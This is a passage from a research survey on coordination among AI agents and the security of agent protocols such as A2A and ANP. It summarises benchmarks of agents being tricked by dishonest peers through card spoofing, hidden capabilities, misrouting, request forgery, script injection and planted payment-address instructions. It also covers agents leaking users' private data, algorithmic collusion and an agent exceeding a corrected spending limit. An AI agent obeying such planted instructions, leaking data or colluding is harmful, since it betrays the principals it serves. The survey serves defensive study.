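| 50 | 33.3% | 18.0% | 26.7% | 0.0% |

The best communication channel depended on the model. DeepSeek-V3.1 succeeded 40.4% of the time when every message went to all agents, 38.9% with messages to chosen agents and 31.5% with shared files. GPT-OSS-120B did best with messages to chosen agents, at 20.3%, and worst when every message went to all agents, at 14.4%. Task difficulty had a much larger effect than the channel. DeepSeek-V3.1 succeeded on 62.0% of easy tasks and 11.7% of hard ones.

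Liu and colleagues then examined the logs of about 300 runs. In 37%, an agent gave its answer before it had enough information. For example, an agent in a team of 100 answered after hearing from only 28 others. In 30%, the agents ended with different answers, and in 29%, an agent received all the data but calculated wrongly. Some runs had more than one of these faults.

A coordination rule could prevent some of these failures, such as a rule that no agent answers until every member has reported. The agents could also let one of them calculate and announce the result, although on hard tasks the teams in which a leader emerged did worse because the leader had too much data to process. A better model or a calculator would do more to fix wrong arithmetic than any protocol.

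### Agents from different developers

Each team so far used a single model. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, tested 32 models, first alone, then with a copy of themselves, and in selected cases with a model from another developer. Two agents had to find a path through a small maze and agree on every move. Each had a map with half the squares hidden. The researchers did not prescribe a message format.

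Most models could solve the mazes alone, even when they had to combine the two half-maps themselves, but nearly all did significantly worse when working with a copy of themselves. In one failure, two agents using Grok 3 exchanged coordinates without saying whether the row or the column came first. One read (1,2) as row 1, column 2, and the other as column 1, row 2. Neither noticed the mismatch, because the start and the goal were at (1,1) and (5,5), which are the same under both conventions.

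In mixed pairs, the result depended heavily on which agent spoke first. OpenAI's o3 opened by defining the coordinates, stating its position and asking for the missing squares, while the weaker GPT-4.1 mini only explained its symbols. When a stronger model wrote the opening messages and then handed over to a weaker one, the weaker model did much better. This suggests that part of the difficulty is setting up common terms, and that agents can use good terms they might not have proposed themselves.

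Davidson and colleagues argue against relying on fixed protocols because nobody can foresee every situation or force every developer to comply. This is a good reason for agents to be able to improvise, but a one-line convention about rows and columns would have prevented the Grok 3 failure, and the successful opening messages worked by establishing such conventions. A standard could define the most common conventions and let the models work out the others.

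### Agents for buyers and sellers

The pairs of agents in the maze shared a goal, but a carrier and its customer only partly share one. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated a market where some agents shop for customers and others represent competing businesses, such as Mexican restaurants and building contractors. A business's agent doesn't know the customer's budget, and the customer's agent doesn't know in advance which businesses can meet the request or at what price.

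The market's own protocol has five actions: searching, sending text messages, proposing an order, paying and fetching new messages. Order proposals give offers a standard form, which A2A lacks. The best models came close to the best possible outcome for customers, but only when an ideal search had already found the right businesses. Results got much worse as the market grew.

All the models also tended to accept the first proposal they received. Responding quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as making a better offer. So a clear format for offers was not enough to make the agents compare them. Software could remove the simplest advantage of speed by enforcing a bidding deadline like the one in Smith's contract net, although an agent might still favour whichever bid came first in the list.

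The findings on search also matter for the IETF's planned discovery standard, because an assistant could use the standard to find carriers and still choose badly among them.

### Do stronger models close the gap?

Most of these scores come from models that developers have since replaced, so low scores from 2025 are a poor guide to what agents can do now. The best later evidence comes from *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Hongyi Du, who also led ProtocolBench. Of 47 CooperBench tasks, a single Claude Opus 4.6 agent completed 26, while two Opus 4.6 agents working as ordinary partners completed 13. The pair's success rate was half the single agent's, as it was with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so this small sample gives no sign that the newer model had narrowed the relative gap.

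*CoCoBench* (2026) reports better results. It tests teams of agents that plan physical tasks in a simulation, and GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 84.8% of 897 tasks. Averaged over all the models tested, success fell from 48.8% with two agents to 43.1% with four, a much smaller drop than in the CooperBench trial. However, the tasks are too different for a direct comparison, and the 84.8% result doesn't show how a single agent would do on the same tasks.

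Different models also led on different kinds of coordination in *CoCoBench*, with Claude Opus 4.8 best at one kind and Qwen3-VL-8B, a far smaller model, best at another. This suggests that coordination is not a single skill that grows with general ability.

Teams can clearly achieve more with better models, which probably also make fewer simple mistakes, such as leaving questions unanswered or getting sums wrong. It is still uncertain whether better models lose less performance by working together. None of these tests used the strongest models of late 2026, which might do much better.

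### Do explicit rules help?

Relic is a system in which coding agents turn repeated problems into rules. Suppose one agent keeps breaking the others' work by changing a shared part of a program. An agent can propose a rule that any such change needs fresh test results and a review by someone else. If the team approves the rule, Relic's software assigns the review to the right role, gives it priority and can block a change that lacks the required evidence. The rule stays in force when new agents join.

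With these rules, two agents using Claude Opus 4.6 completed 28 of the 47 CooperBench tasks. An ordinary pair completed 13 and a single agent completed 26, so the two-task lead over the single agent could easily be chance. Relic also differs from the ordinary pair in other ways, including software that helps choose each agent's next action.

The study's main experiment better isolates the effect of the rules. Du and colleagues gave ten software projects to teams using GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Opus 4.6 or DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They counted how many groups of related tests each finished program passed in full.

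| Set-up | Groups of tests passed in full | Tokens per run (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 8.2% | 3.4 |
| Eight agents with shared work and peer review | 16.0% | 45.2 |
| Structured team without learned rules | 14.1% | 4.3 |
| The same structured team with learned rules | 19.8% | 7.3 |

Adding the rules raised the score by 5.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.0 to 8.6. The rules also raised token use by 70%, so part of the gain may come from the agents doing more work. Teams did better than a single agent here, unlike in CooperBench. These projects were much larger, and a single agent may have been unable to finish them in the 336 steps that each set-up allowed. Coordination takes extra work in both experiments, but on a large enough project the benefit of more agents can outweigh it.

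Another experiment used agents with no memory of earlier projects. Their programs passed 25.4% of the tests when the agents inherited no rules, 34.6% when they received rules from earlier work as text, and 41.2% when software also enforced those rules. The written rules therefore accounted for more than half of the improvement.

This is the clearest evidence that explicit coordination rules help, and it weakens the argument that capable models can always coordinate in free text. However, each team used one model and belonged to one organisation, whose software influenced what every agent did next. A carrier would not let a customer's software steer its agent like this. It might accept a check at a point where the companies' work meets, such as the release of the truck to Zurich.

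*Claim Plane* (2026) proposes a narrower rule, under which coding agents would declare which parts of a program they intend to change and software would enforce those claims. A test on 30 pairs of CooperBench features was planned in July 2026. It could show whether a simple rule brings much of Relic's benefit without the rest of its mechanisms.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies compares the same team of agents from different developers with and without a standard coordination layer. The protocol tests gave the agents a finished plan or a fixed workflow. CooperBench and Silo-Bench left the planning to the agents but used one model per team. Davidson and colleagues combined agents from different developers but did not add a standard set of rules. Relic added rules, but each team's agents came from a single developer.

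A suitable experiment would use agents from three developers, built on different models. Each agent would have its own principal and would be unable to see the other agents' plans. All of them would use A2A. One group of teams would coordinate in free text, a second would receive written rules for commitments and notices of change, and a third would have an extension that enforced those rules. The tasks would include changes partway through, like the postponed customs slot, and every team would have the same token budget.

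An experiment would need about 370 independent tasks per group, rather than the 47 tasks in the comparison, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 55% to 65% at the usual 5% significance level. Running the same tasks in every group could reduce that number.

If written rules worked as well as enforced ones, companies could get most of the benefit from a shared guide that their agents read before starting. If the extension did clearly better, the case for standardising it would be much stronger. If free text did just as well with the newest models, supporters of a standard could no longer claim that agents need it to finish the job, though it might still be worth having as a record of who promised what.

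## Experiments with one dishonest participant

Most agents in these experiments tried to do the job, even when they did it badly. Security researchers test what happens when one agent with valid credentials follows the protocol but lies.

### Validity and authority

Suppose the carrier invoices the food company for 2,310 euros, and the company's payment agent needs an approval before it can pay. It receives one from the warehouse's agent. The message is correctly signed and formatted and refers to the right task, but the warehouse's agent is authorised only to confirm that a truck has arrived, not to approve payments.

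*Agent-Canary-Mas*, from October 2026, turns this distinction into a formula. An object x, such as a message, may lead to an action a only if both conditions on the right hold:

```
authorised(x, a) = valid(x) ∧ allowed(x, a)
```

An object is valid if it meets the protocol's rules on identity, format and interaction. An action that uses the object is allowed if the task's own rules permit it, given the sender's role, the recipients and the context. A signature helps prove that the object is valid, but not that the action is allowed.

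### From a local breach to a harmful outcome

The researchers wrote 975 pairs of tasks in healthcare, finance, logistics, research and travel, and divided them equally between A2A, ANP and the Bot Coordination Service (BCS). In BCS, a central service registers agents and routes their messages. Ant Group developed BCS and employs several of the researchers.

The two versions of a task had the same goal, agents, tools and starting records. The malicious version changed one thing that a legitimate participant controls, such as its description of its own services. The attacker couldn't steal credentials, break encryption or tamper with another agent. The attacks fell into five classes:

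- Identity: the wrong participant fills a role, or gets the credit for another's work.
- Capability: an agent advertises an ability or permission that it lacks, or delivers something outside its stated limits.
- Routing: a participant redirects a message or chooses the next step without the right to do so.
- Content: a participant presents a claim as an established fact, an instruction or an approval.
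- Reuse: an old object, or one from another task, re-enters the work as if it were current.

In one finance task, a supplier asked for payments to go to a new bank account. The company's records showed that the change was still unconfirmed, so the correct decision was to keep the old account. A service that normally handled suppliers' letters held a false record saying the change was confirmed. In the harmless version, no agent asked for this record. In the malicious version, the service described itself as the place to look up such changes, and the coordinating agent chose it. The service replied that the change was confirmed, and the payment agent correctly applied its usual rule and marked the new account as ready.

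The researchers measured two rates. Local success is the share of attacks that achieved their immediate aim, such as getting the coordinator to choose the wrong service. Conversion is the share of those successes that then changed the task's outcome. Across the three models tested, local success was often 90% or more, while conversion ranged from 7.1% to 100%. The table shows the results for GPT-5.6 Terra, which had the lowest average conversion.

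| Class | A2A: local | A2A: conversion | ANP: local | ANP: conversion | BCS: local | BCS: conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 98.0% | 84.9% | 98.0% | 69.0% | 78.0% | 80.6% |
| Capability | 97.3% | 80.7% | 100.0% | 98.3% | 91.3% | 86.8% |
| Routing | 96.9% | 72.5% | 56.7% | 92.7% | 48.3% | 100.0% |
| Content | 98.1% | 88.9% | 89.1% | 12.6% | 93.6% | 47.5% |
| Reuse | 97.6% | 87.1% | 100.0% | 44.8% | 50.0% | 95.3% |

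A company that ranked attacks only by local success could defend against the wrong ones first. Over ANP, content attacks succeeded locally far more often than routing attacks. But few of the locally successful content attacks changed the outcome, while nearly all the locally successful routing attacks did. Multiplying the two rates gives a rough estimate that 11% of all content attacks and 53% of all routing attacks ended in harm.

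Part of this contrast comes from how local success was defined. A content attack counted as a local success once the claim reached the other agent, whether or not that agent believed it. A routing attack counted only once a message went to the wrong recipient or the work took the wrong branch, which is much closer to harm.

Whether a local success led to a harmful outcome also depended on what the later agents did. Some checked a claim against other evidence or refused to act without proof. Others wrote their own scripts to test whether a service was what it appeared to be. The choice of model made some difference. The average conversion rate, meaning the share of local successes that led to a harmful outcome, was 76.1% with GPT-5.6 Terra, 80.2% with MiniMax-M3 and 87.9% with GLM-5.2.

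Some of the A2A figures don't fit the reported design. Each protocol had 50 pairs of identity tasks, and the reported totals imply that each model ran each pair once. Completion rates should therefore be multiples of 2%, yet the A2A results include 99.5%, 99.7% and 99.8%. The researchers may have repeated some runs or calculated these averages differently. Until they explain the discrepancy, readers can conclude little from small differences between the protocols.

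The harm was also simulated. A "payment" was an entry in a test record. The researchers wrote the tasks and scoring rules themselves, with help from language models. The same model that ran the agents also judged any results that needed interpretation, so it could have shared their mistakes.

### Tracing the agent responsible

The researchers also tested whether someone could identify the culprit afterwards. They gave a model the records of harmful runs and asked which agent was to blame. They scored the answers with F1, which combines precision P (the share of accused agents that were guilty) and recall R (the share of guilty agents that the model accused):

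```
F1 = 2PR / (P + R)
```

The average score was 29.7% with only the records that each protocol's software normally keeps. It rose to 95.5% when the researchers added records linking the choice of an agent to the messages that agent sent, the agents that used those messages and the resulting changes.

| Protocol | Normal records | With added links |
|---|---|---|
| A2A | 20.0% | 100.0% |
| ANP | 0.0% | 93.9% |
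| BCS | 69.0% | 92.6% |

In one case, a $50,000 transfer needed approval from a compliance agent. Another agent, which was only supposed to give advice, suggested sending the request to a different recipient. The coordinator followed the suggestion, and the payment's status changed from "pending review" to "approved". The normal A2A records contained the messages and the approval, but did not connect the approval to the suggestion.

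BCS started with the best score because all the routing is visible to its central service. The improved records had a similar advantage, since the researchers ran every agent and could observe them all. In the Zurich shipment, the carrier, the broker and the insurer would each hold part of the evidence, and the company at fault would have a reason to withhold its part. The result shows which records companies should agree to keep and share, but 95.5% is probably an upper limit for a real dispute.

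### A guard that checks authority

*SoK* (2026), a review of multi-agent security, found 44 works that mainly evaluate security. Of these, 42 test an attack or failure, but only 16 of those 42 also test a defence. *Agent-Canary-Mas* is useful partly because it includes a defence.

Its guard checks whether an object's sender, purpose and age fit the way another agent is about to use it. If the fit is unclear, a model reviews the case. The guard can permit the use, restrict it, ask for fresh evidence or reject the object. In the invoice example, it could let the payment agent use the warehouse's message as information but not as an approval. This restriction would stay attached when the payment agent passed the message on.

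The researchers tested the guard on 195 pairs of finance tasks with MiniMax-M3. Each cell below gives the rate without the guard, then with it.

| Protocol | Local success | Conversion | Completed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2A | 90.9% → 48.2% | 72.2% → 20.1% | 99.4% → 96.4% |
| ANP | 91.3% → 64.3% | 53.5% → 46.5% | 100.0% → 96.5% |
| BCS | 76.0% → 48.8% | 70.9% → 27.1% | 100.0% → 92.5% |
| Average | 86.1% → 53.8% | 65.5% → 31.2% | 99.8% → 95.1% |

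Multiplying the averages suggests that the share of attacks ending in harm fell from about 56% to 17%. That is a large improvement, but 17% is still far too high for a system that pays invoices. The guard helped least with ANP, which leaves more decisions to the application and so gives the guard fewer places to intervene. It halved the number of routing attacks that succeeded over ANP, but all the attacks that still succeeded caused harm.

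The guard also prevented some runs from finishing. The worst case was capability attacks over BCS, where completed pairs fell from 100% to 76.7%. A pair counted as complete only if both the harmless and the malicious version produced a final result, so the figures don't show how much honest work the guard blocked. The researchers also did not measure the extra time or model fees. A company might accept a delay on a 50,000-euro transfer but not on every request for a delivery time.

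### Six attacks on A2A systems

In *A2ASecBench*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) attacked a system built from the A2A project's sample code. A host agent received requests from a user and passed work to three remote agents. The researchers adapted the system to travel, healthcare and finance.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Card spoofing | publishes near-copies of another agent's card | 82–83% |
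| Capability cloaking | advertises harmless skills and hides others | 100% |
| Cycle overflow | makes agents pass work around in a loop | 100% |
| Task flooding | leaves many tasks waiting for input | 100% |
| Request forgery | gets an agent to fetch private data for an outsider | 100% |
| Script injection | returns a document with hidden active code | 100% |

These rates are hard to compare. In the spoofing test, an agent had to pick the one genuine card from among ten altered copies. Picking at random would fail 91% of the time, so the models did only slightly better than chance. This is probably due more to the cards than to the models, since a good copy is hard to tell from the original. The script attack counted as a success when the document reached the client agent, whether or not a browser then ran the code, so its rate measures delivery rather than harm.

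Capability cloaking is more clearly harmful. With one such agent in the system, the score on ordinary tasks fell by between a fifth and a third, from 0.853 to 0.682 in travel, from 0.872 to 0.595 in healthcare and from 0.962 to 0.749 in finance.

In the flooding and forgery attacks, the attacker is the user rather than a remote agent, and the host agent passes the harmful request on. Li and colleagues recommend that host agents check what they forward in both directions, and that developers limit the number of waiting tasks and detect loops. Developers can add these ordinary engineering precautions without changing A2A.

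A general-purpose filter was much less effective. The researchers placed NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails between the user and the system, where it could not inspect messages between agents. Flooding still succeeded in 85–91% of attempts and script injection in 91–94%. The filter worked best against request forgery, reducing its success rate to 23–48%, probably because an address inside a private network is easy to recognise.

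All six attacks also worked over ANP, with success rates of 98% for spoofing and 100% for the others. ANP's decentralised identifiers can prove which domain an agent belongs to, but the client still needs a way to identify the correct domain.

### Weaknesses in payment software

A better model can sometimes detect a false claim, but it can't fix flaws in the surrounding software. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (Louck, 2026) calls an attack structural if it works whatever model the agents use, and semantic if its success depends on the model. Louck examined software for Coral, the AP2 payment protocol and uAgents (Fetch.ai's framework for building agents), and created a benchmark called AIP-Bench. The study lists 33 structural weaknesses, including one that combines three of the others.

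| Cause | Number |
|---|---|
| The software accepts information from a registry without checking its integrity | 3 |
| It doesn't confirm that a payment address or user identity belongs to the right party | 3 |
| It exposes secrets, for example in logs | 4 |
| It checks and records a payment in separate steps, so two requests can spend the same money | 9 |
| It doesn't limit what a caller may do | 13 |

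The last group mixes different kinds of weakness, so its evidence that authority is the main problem is weaker than it looks. One AP2 weakness is a clear failure of authority, because the software does not enforce a limit on who may receive a payment. Others are tools without any login check and common website bugs.

Louck combined a false marketplace listing, a leaked secret and a substituted payment address into one attack on Coral's software. The software accepted the attacker's address as the destination for the money, but the test stopped before any transfer.

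The marketplace listing also contained an instruction to the agent, and whether the agent followed it depended heavily on the model. In 180 trials each, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash always used the attacker's address, and GPT-4o did so 68% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the much older Claude 3 Haiku never did. All of these models are well behind the best of late 2026, so the high rates are a poor guide to current agents. The structural weaknesses don't go out of date in the same way, but developers can fix them, and Coral's developers had already fixed one in the next version.

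Louck also built a filter that sits between agents and payment services. It stopped every tested attack in four of the five groups and blocked none of 10,000 harmless requests. But 14 of the weaknesses are in parts of the software that the filter can't inspect, and some of the remaining tests examined code rather than attacking a running service. Google's reward programme for reporting security bugs declined the AP2 findings.

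### Dishonesty in ordinary conversation

An attacker may not need a technical weakness. *ConVerse* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2025) tested 864 attacks on an assistant planning a trip, a house purchase or an insurance package with a service provider's agent. The provider's agent does the job it offers, but also tries to obtain private information or get the assistant to do something its user doesn't want.

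In one example, a property agent asks about a couple's retirement plans, supposedly to find a home that suits an active life. In another, the user needs a guest room because relatives visit, and the assistant should mention the guest room but not who visits, how often or from where. In other attacks, the dishonest agent tries to sell unnecessary services or persuade the assistant to cancel the user's medical appointments.

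The table gives results for the travel tasks. "Plan completed" is the share of the plan's required parts that the assistant finished during the privacy tests.

| Model | Privacy attacks that succeeded | Security attacks that succeeded | Plan completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88.5% | 55.3% | 96.6% |
| Grok 3 | 68.0% | 42.9% | 99.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.2% | 32.6% | 90.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.8% | 4.4% | 95.2% |
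| o3-mini | 53.4% | 17.7% | 75.5% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 32.5% | 2.2% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.6% | 19.0% | 83.1% |

Across all three kinds of task, privacy attacks succeeded in up to 88% of cases and security attacks in up to 60%. Gomaa and colleagues conclude that more capable models leak more. The privacy results support this, probably because an assistant that shares more details can also make a more complete plan. The security results are less clear, because Claude Sonnet 4 completed almost as much of the plan as GPT-5 but rarely took a harmful action.

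Signatures would not have prevented these leaks, because the provider's agent was who it claimed to be. The user's assistant needed a rule about which facts it could share with a provider for this task, and in how much detail. A ban on sharing private data would not work, because an insurer needs to know roughly what a customer owns.

The users and their data were invented, and the assistants could not check a provider's claims against a trusted source. GPT-5 judged every result, including its own. However, a determined attacker could do better than the test suggests. *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (2025), which uses ConVerse to evaluate defences, reports that the provider's agent gives up an attempt after a few turns if the assistant resists.

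### Negotiating down to a weaker protocol

ANP's plan to let agents negotiate their own message formats also makes downgrade attacks possible, in which one side persuades the other to use a less secure option than both could support. Wibowo and Polyzos (2025) warn in *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* that a dishonest agent could do this by claiming a compatibility problem. For example, a carrier's agent might say that it can't read structured data and ask to continue in free text. The food company's software could then no longer check the price field against the spending limit.

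Signatures reveal whether an outsider has altered a proposal in transit, but they don't help when the negotiating partner is dishonest, because that agent signs its own misleading proposal. The assistant needs a minimum standard that it won't negotiate away, such as a rule that any commitment to pay must be in a signed, structured message. Wibowo and Polyzos describe such minimum standards for agent negotiation as unexplored. They base their warning on the protocol's design and did not test it.

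### What better identity would fix

Signed Agent Cards and stronger identity checks would prevent some of these attacks. But in *A2ABreak*, Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) found 11 weaknesses even when they assumed that everyone had switched on all the optional protections, including signed cards. They used a language model to turn the A2A 1.0.0 specification into a formal model with 37 states, then searched it for attacks by a participant that obeys every rule.

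One weakness is that the skills listed on each card are unverified. Another is that A2A identifies only the two parties to each exchange. If a food company's assistant calls a freight broker and the broker calls a carrier, the carrier can't verify that the request began with the food company. A dishonest broker could exploit this to collect login details meant for the carrier. Lotfi and colleagues reported this problem to the A2A project, whose steering committee is working with them on changes to the specification.

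Better cryptography could solve only part of this problem. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska, 2026) describes a prototype that keeps the current caller's identity separate from the evidence of where the caller's authority came from. It rejected 14 of 15 kinds of attack, but missed the other because it did not narrow the meaning of a permission as agents passed it on. In a separate test, an intermediary that held the shared secret key could change the permission and produce valid evidence for the new version. A signature that only the original principal can make would prevent this forgery, but somebody would still have to define what a narrower permission means for a particular job.

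The table sorts the main weaknesses by the kind of remedy they need.

| Weakness | Would better identity fix it? | What the task's rules must add |
|---|---|---|
| An impostor copies an agent's card | yes, if the client knows which key to trust | nothing |
| A service substitutes its own payment address | mostly, if a trusted record links the address to the payee | which payees the principal accepts |
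| A genuine agent exaggerates its skills | only if a trusted third party certifies them | which agents may fill each role |
| A genuine agent approves something outside its role | no | who may approve what, and up to what sum |
| An adviser redirects the work | no | who may choose the next recipient |
| An intermediary widens a permission | partly, if the original principal signs it | how the permission narrows at each step |
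| A genuine provider asks for private data | no | what the assistant may disclose, and in how much detail |
| A partner proposes a weaker format | no | a minimum standard |

Flooding, loops and double payments need neither remedy. Developers can prevent them with limits and more careful software.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes several early proposals for passing authority from one agent to the next. In all of them, each handover should preserve the chain of delegation, narrow the permission, tie it to a particular task and leave evidence for an audit. An A2A extension could give these permissions a common format. The food company would still have to decide that its warehouse can confirm a delivery but can't approve the invoice, and its payment software would have to enforce that decision.

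*MasDrift* (2026) states the general rule that delegation may copy or narrow the user's authority but never create it. Its tests include no dishonest agent, because agents can also break this rule by accident.

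## Arguments about harm when every agent is honest

Agents can cause harm without lying or breaking any rule, as in the shipment to Zurich. The spoiled yoghurt was only a commercial loss, but if the truck had carried insulin and a clinic's agent had cancelled a back-up order because the transport task had reached `COMPLETED`, patients might have gone without it.

Most AI safety research studies one system at a time. Hammond, Chan and colleagues argue in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) that this is not enough, because agents that each serve their own principal faithfully can still produce a disastrous result together. The argument that missing coordination rules are a safety problem even without an attacker depends on five claims, some much better supported than others.

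| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Agents with the same goal can fail because they lack a common rule | experiments |
| Small errors add up along a chain of agents | experiments on particular systems, but no general rate |
| People who each supervise one agent can miss a joint failure | mostly reasoning about who can see what |
| Such failures will cause serious harm in real use | mostly conjecture |
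| Common coordination rules would prevent more harm than they cause | untested |

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues classify failures by the agents' goals and whether the agents are meant to cooperate. In miscoordination, agents have the same goal but fail to reach it. In conflict, their goals differ but overlap, and they miss an outcome that would have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. Collusion is cooperation between agents that ought to compete, such as rival sellers.

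To illustrate miscoordination, they trained one copy of GPT-3.5 to pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, as drivers do in the United States, and another to pull over to the left, as in India. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training, because they lacked a shared convention. In a job involving several companies, the equivalent would be a lack of shared rules for the order of steps and for announcing changes.

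Agents in the driving test couldn't agree on a side beforehand, whereas A2A agents can usually exchange messages before they act. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as AI improves, except where agents can't communicate or have too little time to do so. The coding and maze experiments described earlier show that agents can still fail to coordinate when they are able to communicate, though those experiments also used older models.

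As an example of conflict, Hammond and colleagues imagine an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later. Assistants could reserve trucks in the same way. Each would serve its own user well, but carriers would turn away other customers and then drive half empty. The missing functions are a way to make bookings binding, such as a deposit that the customer loses by cancelling, and a way to resolve competing claims.

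The evidence here comes mainly from simulations. In one, Piatti and colleagues tested 15 language models that had to share fish stocks, pasture or a limit on pollution. The best models avoided using up the resource in only 54% of runs, according to Hammond and colleagues. Current models may do better, but greater ability doesn't remove conflicting incentives. A carrier still has a reason to hide the lowest price it would accept, and a buyer to hide its budget, so they can miss a deal that would have suited both.

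Collusion fits the argument less well. When German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms, margins rose by 28% in local markets with two competitors, according to Hammond and colleagues. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) gives about 36% for markets with two or three competitors, possibly from a later version of the same research. The algorithms were not language models, and they coordinated too well without a protocol or any channel for talking to one another. The missing function was a check on the behaviour of the whole group, which is a reason for better oversight but not for a coordination layer.

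### How errors add up

Suppose a job passes through five agents in a row. Each hand-off succeeds 95% of the time, the failures are independent, and any failure ruins the job. The chance that the whole job succeeds is:

```
0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77
```

If each hand-off fails 5% of the time, a job with five hand-offs fails 23% of the time, and a job with ten fails 40% of the time. For a job with five hand-offs to succeed 95% of the time, each hand-off would have to succeed 99% of the time.

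*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same formula for chains of models under attack but describes it as a rough upper bound on failure, because later agents can partly make up for earlier errors.

Correlated errors raise the success rate of the whole job when each agent's error rate stays the same. Suppose 3% of jobs contain an ambiguity that all five agents misread, and the remaining errors are independent. Each agent still fails 5% of the time, but the whole job succeeds 87% of the time, because more of the failures occur in the same jobs. If all the errors coincided, the success rate would be 95%.

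So correlation makes a simple chain more reliable, but it makes checking less useful. The next table assumes that someone checks each hand-off and corrects a certain share of the errors.

| Errors corrected | Errors left per hand-off | Whole job succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| none | 5% | 77% |
| 40% | 3% | 86% |
| 80% | 1% | 95% |

These shares are illustrative, but a checker with the same blind spots as the agent it checks will correct fewer errors. Adding more checkers may not help much either. If three checkers each miss 20% of errors independently, only 0.8% of errors get past all three, compared with 20% if they all miss the same ones.

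There is good evidence that language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among accurate models and among those from the same developer. The research covered more than 350 models, and Reid and colleagues report that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a question with three wrong options, chance would give 33%. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable.

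Using agents from different developers may therefore protect a company less than it expects. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 among people. Some of this correlation is probably unavoidable, since an unlikely event makes all sensible forecasters wrong in the same direction. The human figures come from other research, so the comparison is rough.

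Real chains of agents don't follow the formula exactly. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite 100 news articles repeatedly in different styles, and tested how many factual questions it could still answer from the text. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite, so each rewrite lost an average of about 6% of the remaining correct answers. The test used an old model and was harsh, because a humorous version for teenagers may drop facts on purpose. A departure time in a structured field would survive copying much better.

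Later agents don't necessarily correct earlier mistakes. Reid and colleagues describe a study by Barrak of a team with a planner, an executor and a critic. A flawed initial plan was the best single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. Agents can also make an error worse, which the formula doesn't account for. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) includes this possibility by tracking whether successive agents correct, weaken, preserve or amplify a false claim.

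*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists as an open question when groups of agents amplify errors and when they reduce them. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) proposes measuring how each agent responds to faulty input and combining the results. This method predicts where errors spread more strongly, but not how often a particular shipment will fail.

The arithmetic also leaves out failures like the one in the Zurich shipment, where every hand-off succeeded.

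### Supervising one agent but not the joint plan

If each company in the Zurich shipment had asked a careful employee to approve everything its agent did, all four employees would probably have approved. The broker's employee would have seen a sensible request to avoid a wait at the border. The carrier's would have seen a change of date that looked harmless, the insurer's a valid policy, and the food company's three completed bookings. More human approval would have helped only if one of them could see both the new date and the policy.

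*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) describes a similar problem inside a team of agents. The coordinator has formal authority but sees little of the other agents' reasoning, while those agents control the work but lack the wider context. The people involved can become what the researcher Elish calls "moral crumple zones", taking the blame for failures they could not have prevented.

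Records often have the same gap. In an example from *Auditable Agents* (2026), agent A gives a task to agent B, which uses another company's software to fetch sensitive data. The log shows B's request but not that A started the task. Ordinary A2A records also had this gap in the attribution tests described earlier.

Authority can go out of date in the same way. Reid and colleagues give the example of a buyer that authorises its agent to spend $20,000 on server hardware, then corrects the limit to $10,000 while the agent is still negotiating. The agent checks its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. Neither agent lies, and the seller has no way of knowing about the correction. The buyer's agent could avoid the mistake by checking again just before it commits, and a cooling-off period would give the buyer a chance to cancel.

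Most of these examples are invented, so they show how supervision can fail but not how often it does. Reid and colleagues note that public incident databases mainly capture failures that have already become public, and that companies have reputational reasons not to disclose the rest.

### What opacity protects

The carrier has good reasons to keep its agent opaque. The agent's working notes may contain other customers' bookings, the lowest price the carrier would accept and its route-planning method. If the food company could read them, it could bargain harder or pass them to a competitor. A patient whose assistant books hospital transport has a similar interest in keeping medical details from the carrier.

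But opacity also prevents the food company from noticing that the carrier's agent has misunderstood the job. It can't test the whole group in advance either, because it has no copy of the other companies' agents. Reid and colleagues suggest that the companies test their agents together in a shared environment, with the results visible to every company.

Companies can reduce the conflict by sharing the facts that others depend on and keeping their reasoning private. The carrier could announce a new departure time without explaining why it chose it. With cryptographic methods, an agent could even prove that its principal has enough money for a purchase without revealing the balance. But sharing only selected facts works only if each company knows which ones matter to the others, and in the Zurich shipment the carrier knew nothing about the policy.

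### Infrastructure around the agents

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, propose systems outside the agents that would make their dealings safer. They compare training an agent to training a driver, and their own proposals to traffic lights and speed cameras. The proposals have three functions:

- Attribution: identity binding links an agent's actions to a person or company. Certificates describe its properties, such as which tools it can use, and an agent ID identifies one running copy of it.
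- Interaction: oversight layers let a person stop or correct an agent, and commitment devices such as escrow make promises enforceable. Separate channels for agents' traffic make it easier to contain an incident.
- Response: incident reports collect information about harm, and rollbacks undo an agent's actions.

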